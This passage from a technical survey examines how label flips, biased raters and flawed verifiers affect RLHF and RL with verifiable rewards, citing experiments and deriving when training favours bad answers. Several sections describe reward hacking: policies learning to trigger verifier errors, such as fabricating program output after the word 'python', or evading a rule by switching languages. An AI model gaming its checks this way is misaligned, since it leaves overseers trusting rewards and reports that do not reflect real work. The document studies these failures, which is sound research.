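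A bias too weak to reverse most verdicts also ends up in the reward. The earlier rater adds 0.005 to an answer's score for each additional word, and a reward model that does the same reproduces the rater's preferences exactly. Nothing in the data indicates that length was the rater's mistake rather than part of what makes an answer good. A policy could then gain 1.5 points of reward by adding 300 empty words.

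The essay *bias in rationality is much worse than noise* makes the same point using the example of a person whose answers average $31.25, where unbiased answers would average $25. As answers accumulate, random noise becomes a less plausible explanation for the gap. Two explanations remain: the person has a simple preference distorted by anchoring (being pulled towards a number they have just seen), or a more complicated preference and no bias. Both fit the answers about equally well, so choosing between them requires an assumption or evidence from outside the ratings.

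### Experiments with flipped labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed random labels in four public preference datasets and used the data to train reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. When 30% of the labels were wrong, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. The researchers report that performance held until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, but this understates the loss, because guessing would score 50%. For example, a model whose accuracy fell from 75% to 67.5% would keep nine-tenths of its peak accuracy but lose nearly a third of its advantage over guessing.

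As flips increased, the reward models' confidence fell much as the formula predicts, with the probabilities they gave to the better answer moving towards 0.5. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so the gap between scores can shrink a lot before accuracy falls. Confidence fell fastest on HH-RLHF and LMSYS, and Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF already contained more errors. Each independent source of random error multiplies the signal by 1 − 2p, where p is its error rate. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, flipping another 30% at random therefore leaves 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the signal, equivalent to a single flip rate of 40%.

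Researchers have also reversed labels to try to correct them. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained policies on the original and altered labels with DPO, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each policy's answers with those of the starting model. The altered labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. With 4,000 test prompts per dataset, a win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so only the HH-RLHF gain is clear.

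That gain suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong, at least by Claude's standard. The same procedure would make a local inversion worse. A reward model trained on the example rater's labels matches the majority of them in each class. Reversing the labels that differ from its predictions would correct all 45 errors on ordinary comparisons, but it would also reverse all 20 correct labels on comparisons involving unwelcome truths. Overall accuracy would rise from 87.5% to 90%, while accuracy on unwelcome truths would fall from 20% to zero.

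In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) held the number of wrong labels fixed and varied which ones were wrong. Their policies controlled simulated robots. A program labelled pairs of short movements by comparing their true reward, and the researchers then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels. They trained with RIME, a 2024 method designed for random flips, which treats a label as suspect if it conflicts strongly with the reward model's prediction. The table gives the average final return (higher is better) over five runs with 30% of labels flipped.

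| Which labels were wrong | Walker | Half Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Those on pairs with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Those on pairs the reward model found hardest to separate | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Those on similar movements that it also found hard to separate | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 70 to 194, but some of the differences were large. On Walker, errors tied to joint forces did much less harm than random ones, perhaps because RIME could detect the pattern. On Half Cheetah, errors did the most harm on the pairs that were hardest for the reward model to separate. These errors form a local inversion, because all the labels in that class, and no others, were wrong. RIME is poorly suited to finding them, since the reward model makes no firm prediction about these pairs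 that a wrong label could contradict.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that do not try to remove errors. At least one of them beat RIME in 94% of the settings on Half Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place in 75% of settings on average, so RIME did worse than expected only on Half Cheetah.

Systematic errors can be much less harmful than random ones. In one test, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 7B labelled pairs of pictures for a pole-balancing task. It mislabelled 45.8% of them, yet the resulting policy scored −201, compared with −2,237 for random flips at the same rate. Most of the model's errors were on nearly identical pictures, where a wrong choice does little harm.

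### Losses that allow for flips

If a developer knows roughly how often labels are wrong, the training loss can take that into account. Let L(w, l) be the usual loss for a pair with recorded winner w and loser l, and L(l, w) the loss if the label were the other way round. Label smoothing, which in DPO goes by the name conservative DPO, mixes the two:

$$(1-e)\,L(w,l) + e\,L(l,w)$$

With *e* = 0.2, each label counts as 80% of a vote for the recorded winner and 20% of a vote for the loser. This discourages the model from becoming certain about any single label, which helps when it might otherwise memorise mistakes. But it repeats the shrinkage caused by flips instead of undoing it. In the example with *p* = 0.9, the recorded probability of 0.74 becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.644, and the margin falls from 1.05 to 0.59.

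Chowdhury and colleagues instead looked for a loss that would equal the clean loss on average, once random flips had done their work. The solution subtracts the reversed loss:

$$\hat L(w,l) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

With *e* = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Suppose A is the correct winner. The 80% of labels that are right each contribute 1.33 L(A, B) − 0.33 L(B, A), and the 20% that are wrong each contribute 1.33 L(B, A) − 0.33 L(A, B). On average, the L(B, A) terms cancel and exactly one L(A, B) remains. The loss therefore recovers the true probability of 0.9 and the margin of 2.20 from the recorded probability of 0.74.

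The correction works only on average. It increases the effect of every label on the model, including the wrong ones, and relies on the right ones outnumbering them. Its guarantee assumes a single known flip rate below one half. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. If the held-out labels contain the same bias, cross-validation will not reveal it.

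The researchers tested the losses by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with labels randomly flipped at a rate of 40%. A separate model scored how positive the reviews were, with a maximum of 1. After 1,000 steps, the corrected loss scored 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. With a separate reward model followed by PPO, the corrected loss scored 0.94, label smoothing 0.87 and the ordinary loss 0.78. The corrected loss is clearly effective against the errors it was designed for, while label smoothing helped with PPO and hurt with DPO. Because the errors were random, the test provides no evidence about biased raters.

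### Treating wrong labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do without a common flip rate. Their method, R3M, assumes that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong, and gives each comparison *i* its own correction δᵢ:

$$P(w_i \succ l_i) = \sigma\big(r(w_i) - r(l_i) + \delta_i\big)$$

A positive δᵢ accounts for a label that the scores cannot explain. A penalty of λ|δᵢ|, with λ between 0 and 1, keeps most corrections at zero. Training alternates between two steps. With the scores fixed, the best correction is

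$$\delta_i = \max\big\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - \big(r(w_i) - r(l_i)\big),\; 0\big\}$$

The algorithm holds the corrections fixed and updates the scores as usual. If λ is 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so a label gets a correction whenever the reward model scores the recorded loser higher.

In effect, R3M caps each label's pull on the margin at λ. In ordinary fitting, that pull equals 1 minus the probability that the reward model assigns to the label, so it is nearly 1 when that probability is close to 0.

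Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on simulated robots with several kinds of error. One was a systematic bias in which the simulated rater gave too much weight to the end of each movement. When this bias was strongest, R3M raised performance on Half Cheetah from 69% to 79% of what training on the true reward achieved. In another test, they reversed the clearest comparisons in each batch. With a quarter of the labels reversed, ordinary fitting reached 9% and R3M reached 21%.

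They also applied R3M to DPO, using the original human labels in two datasets. R3M raised DPO's win rate over the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. With 800 test prompts per task, each win rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so these gains are encouraging but not conclusive. R3M gave positive corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, and Claude 3 agreed with those labels less often than with the rest.

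R3M's learned rewards are guaranteed to approach the true ones if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. The error bound contains a term proportional to the fraction of comparisons that are outliers. A rater's stable bias violates the condition because it keeps that fraction constant. If the bias makes 80 of the first 1,000 labels wrong, it will make about 80,000 of the first million wrong, and the term never shrinks. Random flips at a constant rate violate the condition too. The proof also sets the penalty so high that the best value of every δᵢ is zero, so the same bound covers ordinary fitting and the case for preferring R3M rests on its experiments.

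The rater whose judgements are inverted on unwelcome truths is a useful test of all these methods. The table shows the margin each method would learn with unlimited data and a reward model that can tell the two classes apart. Positive margins favour the correct answer.

| Method | Ordinary comparisons | Correct answer unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 2.94 | −1.39 |
| Label smoothing, *e* = 0.125 | 1.64 | −0.97 |
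| Corrected loss, *e* = 0.125 | grows without limit | −2.20 |
| R3M, λ = 0.5 | 3.61 | −1.95 |

Every method leaves the inversion in place, and two make it worse. The corrected loss assumes that the rater's overall error rate, 12.5%, applies to both classes. On unwelcome answers, where only 20% of labels are correct, it therefore treats most of those correct labels as flips and estimates their true share at only 10%. R3M treats the same correct labels as outliers because they are in the minority. Label smoothing reduces the inverted margin, but only by weakening every preference.

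The corrected loss would work if the developer knew the flip rate of each class. With *e* = 0.8 for unwelcome answers, its weights become −0.33 and 1.33, which in effect reverses the labels. But to find that rate, someone first has to suspect that the class is a problem and then get trusted labels from it.

A stronger form of robustness would not help either. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue that a truly robust method should learn the same model even under severe label noise, a property called redescending. In classic robust statistics, methods with this property give extreme outliers no influence. When most labels in a class are wrong, the correct ones are the outliers, so such a method could ignore them.

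### Does tolerance of label noise answer the worry about rater errors?

According to a long-standing argument about AI risk, human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a model that accurately predicts their ratings will also learn their errors, and a capable policy trained to maximise those ratings will find the cases where the raters are wrong. One objection is that neural networks can learn well even when most of their training labels are wrong. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* reports test accuracy above 90% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, even with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one.

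That result is possible because the correct label is still the most common one when the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits. About 10.9% of the images of a 7 are labelled 7, and about 9.9% carry each wrong label, a difference that is detectable in a large enough dataset. Diluting preference comparisons in the same way would give a flip rate of 49.5% and an index of 1/101. The sign would still be right, but by the formula from Chowdhury and colleagues, training would need about 10,000 times as much data.

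The result depends on the errors having no pattern. If someone labelled every 7 as a 1 and every other digit correctly, about 90% of the labels would be right, far more than in the MNIST experiment, but the network would learn to call a 7 a 1. The correct label has to be the most common one for each kind of input, which a high overall share of correct labels does not guarantee. Random errors also do harm. Jiang and Yang (2020), in *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*, note that deep networks tend to memorise wrong labels, which makes them less accurate on clean test data.

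Tolerance of random noise therefore does not answer the argument about predictable errors. A better objection is that such errors may do limited harm, because a language model learns from vast amounts of text before it is trained on any ratings, and the penalty in RLHF keeps it close to its starting point. On this view, a modest bias in the ratings should produce a modest flaw, such as some sycophancy. The usual reply is that the text also contains many examples of people flattering and misleading one another, so pre-training could make raters' weaknesses easier to learn.

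The RM-Bench result described earlier partly supports the reply. The Skywork reward model started from a pre-trained language model and still scored style as if it were quality, though the benchmark does not show whether this preference came from its labels. The inversion was slight, however, as someone expecting modest flaws would predict.

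## What reinforcement learning does when the judge is worse than chance

An accident at OpenAI shows what a completely reversed reward does. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes experiments in which people picked the best of four continuations of a text, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the kind they preferred. One task called for positive sentiment, and the researchers instructed raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. Then a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished.

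OpenAI notes that a reversed reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the penalty for moving away from the reference model. This makes sense if "the reward" means everything that training maximises, r − βD, where r is the reward model's score, D is the distance from the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. Reversing all of it gives −r + βD, which rewards low scores and unnatural text. Reversing the penalty a second time gives −r − βD, which still rewards low scores but requires the policy to stay fluent.

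The raters' judgements were accurate, and the model learned from them what people disliked. More accurate ratings would only have helped it find worse text. A judge with J = −1 provides as much information as a perfect one, because reversing its judgements makes them all correct.

### From error rates to the direction of training

Most inverted judges are wrong less consistently than that. Rad and colleagues worked out how GRPO responds to any combination of error rates, assuming that the errors are random. Take one prompt, and let *p* be the share of the policy's answers that are bad. An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected answer earns 0, so the average reward is

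$$q = \text{TPR}\,(1-p) + \text{FPR}\,p = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Putting these into GRPO's formula for the advantage gives, on average in a large group,

$$A_{\text{good}} = \frac{\text{TPR}-q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{bad}} = \frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives J/σ. Since σ is positive whenever rewards vary, the sign of J determines which kind of answer training favours.

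Suppose half the answers are bad, and the judge accepts 60% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Then J is 0.3, the average reward is 0.45 and σ is about 0.50. Good answers get an average advantage of +0.30 and bad ones −0.30, a gap of +0.60. If the judge instead accepts 30% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, the gap becomes −0.60, but the developer would see the same average reward and σ at this point.

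The gap determines how the policy changes. Each update moves the log-odds of a bad answer, log(p/(1 − p)), by an amount proportional to −p(1 − p)J/σ. Converting log-odds back into a share brings in another factor of p(1 − p), so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero. If J is negative, it grows towards one. If J is zero, the reward gives no direction and the policy drifts at random.

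As long as J stays positive, random errors change how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. Progress is also slow when nearly all answers are good or nearly all are bad, and it is impossible if the policy never produces a good answer. The result assumes small updates, no penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a policy that cannot learn to trigger the judge's errors.

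Rad and colleagues did not test what the equation implies for local inversion. GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so what matters is the judge's J on that prompt. The earlier rater who is inverted on unwelcome truths has a respectable average J, but the reward would still favour bad answers on those prompts. Training on ordinary prompts could counteract this, because all the prompts train the same network and a general habit of accuracy might carry over. But a policy that can recognise unwelcome truths could also learn to treat them differently.

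### Tests with deliberately wrong rewards

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems with unit tests, then accepted or rejected programs at random according to chosen error rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on its first attempt. The table gives its average score over five runs for each setting.

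| J | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changes where the equation predicts, but the size of the collapse is harder to explain. At the start of training, the gap at J = −0.1 is about −0.2, less than a third the size of the gap in the run that accepted 70% of bad programs, yet the score moved seven times as far. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer answers that exceed the length limit and earn nothing, which adds to the wrong rejections. The experiment included only one negative value of J, so it is better evidence for the reversal than for any particular speed of decline.

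The two runs at J = 0.3 differ because σ depends on the type of error. When 87% of programs are bad, a judge that makes only false rejections accepts very few programs, which makes σ small and the gap about 1.6. A judge that makes only false acceptances accepts most programs, and the gap is about 0.7. In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the calculated gap is still larger for the stricter judge, but only by about 0.75 to 0.60, because that judge often accepts nothing in a group, and the group then contributes nothing to training.

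Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a similar boundary in mathematics. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards for every answer to a randomly chosen share of questions. With clean rewards, the model's score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 75.9%. It still reached 72.0% with 40% of questions flipped, where J is 0.2, but training failed at 50%, where J is zero.

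Much of the climb from 5% did not require correct marking, so the small difference between 72.0% and 75.9% is a poor measure of the harm done by the flips. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First I need to", whether or not the answer was correct. The model reached 70.2% before its answers became so long that they ran out of space. Flipped rewards added 1.8 points to that level, about a third of what clean rewards added. The comparison is rough because it uses peak scores, but it suggests that the flips removed most of the benefit of checking answers.

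This experiment does not test local inversion either. Its 150 training steps covered at most about 19,000 of the 57,000 questions, so few questions came up twice, and the flips did not target any particular kind of question. Reward models' errors are less evenly spread. When Lv and colleagues trained policies on open-ended questions with real reward models, one with 75% accuracy worked nearly as well as one with 85%, but one with 65% did much worse. By the formula 1 − 2*e*, 65% accuracy corresponds to an index of 0.3, higher than the 0.2 that was enough in the maths experiment. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that a policy that learns well despite random flips may not do so with an equally inaccurate reward model.

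Tolerance also depends on the policy. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same maths experiment when 30% of questions were flipped. At that rate J is 0.4, so the equation predicts slower learning, not collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the model's poor tolerance to weak reasoning. This is plausible, because a policy that rarely finds a correct answer gets only a weak signal favouring correct answers, and chance variation can outweigh it.

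PPO may have made the problem worse. If all the answers to a question are wrong, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, whether or not the rewards are flipped. PPO compares each reward with an expected score that it learns across many questions, so flipping the rewards for that question can give all the wrong answers a positive advantage. These errors average out over enough questions, but they could destabilise a policy that gets most questions wrong.

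### One wrong reward or a whole group

One judge can give a better training signal than another with the same J. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short Python problems with three unit tests each and flipped 10% of the test results in four ways. The table gives the best score on 90 validation problems, where 1 means every program passed every test.

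| Results flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for all answers in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all answers in a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips to a whole group lowered performance by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while flips to individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, the pattern contradicts Lv and colleagues, who flipped whole questions because they expected flips to individual answers to have little effect on final performance.

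Normalisation is a likely reason for the difference. If a judge reverses every reward in a group, every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. When this happens with probability *e*, the average advantage is (1 − *e*)A − *e*A = (1 − 2*e*)A, so the clean ranking is preserved on average if *e* is below 0.5. Reversing rewards individually can create a ranking where none should exist. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are wrong. Reversing the whole group gives them all a reward of 1, and the policy learns nothing. Reversing one reward gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, which strongly reinforces an arbitrary wrong answer.

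Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. Average scores late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean result up to a rate of 20%, fell by 2 points at 30%, and dropped sharply at 40%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the study does not establish a safe error rate. They also redrew the flips each time a prompt came up, so a group with reversed rewards on one visit would usually have correct rewards on the next. A judge with a persistent blind spot would instead push training in the same direction every time.

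Rubrics test persistent reversal more directly. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) used checklist-style rubrics both to reward models during training and to give them hints, which were gradually withdrawn. According to Gupta and Joshi, negating the rubrics cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving them incomplete caused a much gentler decline. They interpret the negated rubrics as making J negative and the incomplete ones as making it smaller but still positive. The collapse fits this interpretation, although misleading hints could have contributed if the negation affected them too.

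### When slower learning becomes a permanent loss

The prediction that random errors only slow training assumes that training can continue for as long as necessary. The coding runs by Rad and colleagues ended after 1,410 steps, when clean rewards had added 8.0 points and the two settings at J = 0.3 had added 3.2 and 1.8. These scores are compatible with all the runs eventually reaching the same level, but the runs were too short to show that they would. A developer limited to 1,410 steps would get a worse model from the noisy rewards, even if further training would close the gap.

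A penalty for leaving the reference model, usually based on a measure of distance called KL divergence, can make the loss permanent. The penalty pulls harder as the policy moves away, until it balances the push from the reward. If p_ref is the reference model's share of bad answers and p* is the share at which training settles, the balance is

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} = -k\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^*(1-p^*)$$

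where *k* is larger when the learning rate is higher or the penalty is weaker. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are bad and *k* is 4. A perfect verifier reduces the share of bad answers to 18%. The earlier judge that accepts 60% of good answers and 30% of bad ones reduces it only to 36%, and with those rates swapped the share rises to 64%. More training changes none of these figures.

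The penalty thus limits the damage from an inverted judge, but it also prevents a weak judge from matching a perfect one. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that combined random label flips with a KL penalty and a fixed training length. The flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Those experiments omitted clipping, a standard limit on how far each update can change the policy. Restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test, so label errors and the penalty cannot explain the whole loss.

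### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

Some experiments seem to contradict the equation. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with correct rewards and with several kinds of faulty reward. Correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, but random rewards raised it by 21.4 and rewards for matching incorrect labels by 24.1. Random rewards have a J of zero, and incorrect labels give a J below zero if any wrong answers match them, because correct answers are never rewarded.

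The gains depend heavily on the model and the benchmark. Shao and colleagues found that the same rewards often did not improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Gupta and Joshi add that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. Researchers disagree about why Qwen improved on MATH-500.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement to clipping, which stops an update from pushing a word's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, an update can raise a word from 1% to 1.2% before clipping stops the upward push. A word at 90% would need to reach 108% to hit the limit, so clipping never stops its upward pushes. It can stop downward pushes on either word. Clipping can therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write, even if upward and downward pushes are equally common. Qwen2.5-Math tends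 to solve problems in the style of computer code, which may help it find correct answers.

This explanation is compatible with the derivation by Rad and colleagues, who found that clipping has only a minor effect when updates are small. At J = 0, the main effect of the reward disappears, so even clipping's minor effect might matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping can explain the gains. It concludes that clipping under random rewards mostly changes how varied the model's answers are, and that the bias it introduces is too small to teach the model anything useful. It attributes the gains to the strength of the model and reports them in some models outside the Qwen family too.

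In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released later, neither model completed any problem exactly. Random rewards might therefore have made Qwen more likely to recall answers it had memorised.

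Formatting also inflated the apparent gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, which wraps each question in a standard format, made the model score much worse before this training. Much of the improvement during training only restored the score the model could already achieve without the template.

Researchers generated new arithmetic problems to remove the effect of memorisation, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and fully reversed rewards quickly reduced the model's ability. This is good evidence that random rewards do not teach mathematics in general. It is weaker evidence that memorisation explains all of the MATH-500 gains, since code-style reasoning might help more with varied competition problems than with long calculations.

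*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for the mechanism inside Qwen models and identified layers that appear to switch them from reasoning to recall. But it counted test questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the study was meant to explain, because the model could also have learned to solve them by reasoning better.

Memorisation is the best-supported explanation for much of the gain on MATH-500, but it does not easily explain gains in other model families. The explanations can each be partly right, since a memorised answer is one of the things a model already tends to write. In each case, the improvement comes from abilities or memories that the model had before reinforcement learning, not from information in the random rewards.

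Some of the labels behind the incorrect-label result may be correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Zhu and Kang built labels from a model's answers that had been marked wrong, and found that 16.4% of them were right. They had been mismarked because of incomplete answer keys or failed equivalence checks. Replacing all the correct labels with genuinely wrong ones reduced average accuracy across five maths benchmarks by 9.8 points compared with clean training. Incorrect labels are also a milder test than a fully reversed reward, because each label reinforces one particular wrong answer, which may still come from mostly sound reasoning, while a reversed reward reinforces every wrong answer, however bad the reasoning.

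## Errors that training teaches the model to trigger

The equation from Rad and colleagues treats a judge's error rates as constants, which is reasonable for random errors. But the rate of a systematic error depends on how often the policy writes the kind of answer that causes it, and training changes what the policy writes.

An exploitable error is a systematic false acceptance that the policy can learn to trigger. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer, plus any wrong answer that contains a particular word. Before training, the policy uses the word in 2% of its answers, right or wrong, and gets 20% of questions right. The false-positive rate is 2% and J is 0.98, which is nearly perfect. But an answer with the word always earns 1, while an answer without it earns 0.2 on average, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, the false-positive rate is 100%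 and J is zero, even though the verifier hasn't changed. All the answers in a group then earn the same reward, and the policy stops learning.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in the verifier for a simple task, adding and subtracting decimals (e.g. 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756). A program can compute the exact answer, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the flawed reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four answers to each. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 fresh questions after training.

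| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
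| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three outcomes. Random errors and systematic rejections caused a delay, in which accuracy rose more slowly towards roughly the level that clean training reached. The delay could still be large, since OLMo was 13.5 points short after 500 steps when half of its correct answers were rejected. Accepting near misses or "Certainly" caused a plateau, in which accuracy rose and then stopped well below the clean level, and accepting "python" caused a collapse. With near misses, the false-positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50, which left almost no difference in reward for the model to learn from.

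The two words had such different effects because the models learned a different behaviour with each. They put "Certainly" at the start of otherwise ordinary reasoning, but with "python" they wrote a short program and, having no way to run it, made up its output. One such answer gave −33.054 for the sum above instead of 79.637. The verifier accepted it, so training reinforced writing a program and making up its output, along with the word itself.

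A plateau also leaves more of the model's ability intact. With 16 attempts per question, the "Certainly" version of Qwen found the right answer at least once on 90.0% of questions, close to the 91.0% after clean training. The "python" version did so on 4.0%. But the plateau's gain in single-attempt accuracy is smaller than it looks. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6%, but it scored 53.3% when the researchers sampled its answers less randomly, which is only 11 points below the "Certainly" run's final score.

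The initial error rate was a poor guide to how much damage training would do. Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.4 points, while a trigger that was rare at the start could destroy it. In another test, the researchers restricted the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer to accepting them on only one side. The restricted verifier made fewer mistakes on any given set of answers, yet it produced worse models, especially with OLMo. This is likely because errors on both sides leave the right answer in the middle of the accepted range, while errors on one side push the model to overestimate or underestimate.

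### Which triggers do harm

Two measurements taken before training helped to predict the outcome. The first is how often the trigger already appears in the policy's answers. The second is its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have received from a perfect verifier:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of answers containing trigger t, and A* is the advantage computed from correct rewards. In the earlier group of eight answers, the two correct ones each had an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. In that group, a word that appears in both correct answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3, or 0.96, while a word that appears only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

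Egashira and colleagues tested these predictors by training OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before training. Four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
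| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with correct answers spread through the policy's writing and produced a plateau, whether or not they were common at first. When phrases associated with wrong answers were common, the policy learned them before it learned the task. With "reason step by", it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. The policy moved away from less common phrases associated with wrong answers as it learned to answer correctly, and they did little harm.

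The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, so a modest difference in frequency may determine whether an error is harmless or ruinous. The experiment also provides little evidence about very rare triggers, because even the "less common" phrases appeared in one answer in 20. A developer can calculate conditional advantage only with correct labels and only for a trigger that someone already suspects.

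Both predictors depend on the policy as well as the verifier. When the researchers started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, the model never wrote "python" during training, so the error that had ruined the other models had no effect. But accepting near misses, which had only made the other models plateau, made this one collapse under most of the tolerances they tried.

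The effect also depends on how reliably the verifier makes the error. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error at all. This makes sense because a correct answer earns a reward of 1 every time, while the trick works only half the time.

These are planted errors in one narrow task, and real verifiers may have several faults at once. Within that task, though, the same outcomes appeared across three random seeds, in a model with 32 billion parameters, and with two other training algorithms (apart from a slight late decline in one case).

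### Why wrongful rejection does less harm

A policy can escape the systematic rejection of correct answers by writing them differently, and they then earn the reward they should. But if it exploits the systematic acceptance of wrong answers, it keeps earning full reward without getting better at the task.

In one test, Egashira and colleagues set the verifier to reject every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected almost everything, but the models soon learned to get around the rule. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Accuracy then rose, though later than usual.

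That accuracy measures only whether the sum is right. A wrongful rejection can leave it intact and still teach the model unwanted habits, such as answering an English question in Chinese. If a verifier rejects every answer to a category of questions, the policy cannot avoid rejection by writing differently, and it gets no useful signal there. Gupta and Joshi cite *TinyV*, which studied correct answers that real maths checkers reject and found that fixing these wrongful rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

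### Errors with no general trick to learn

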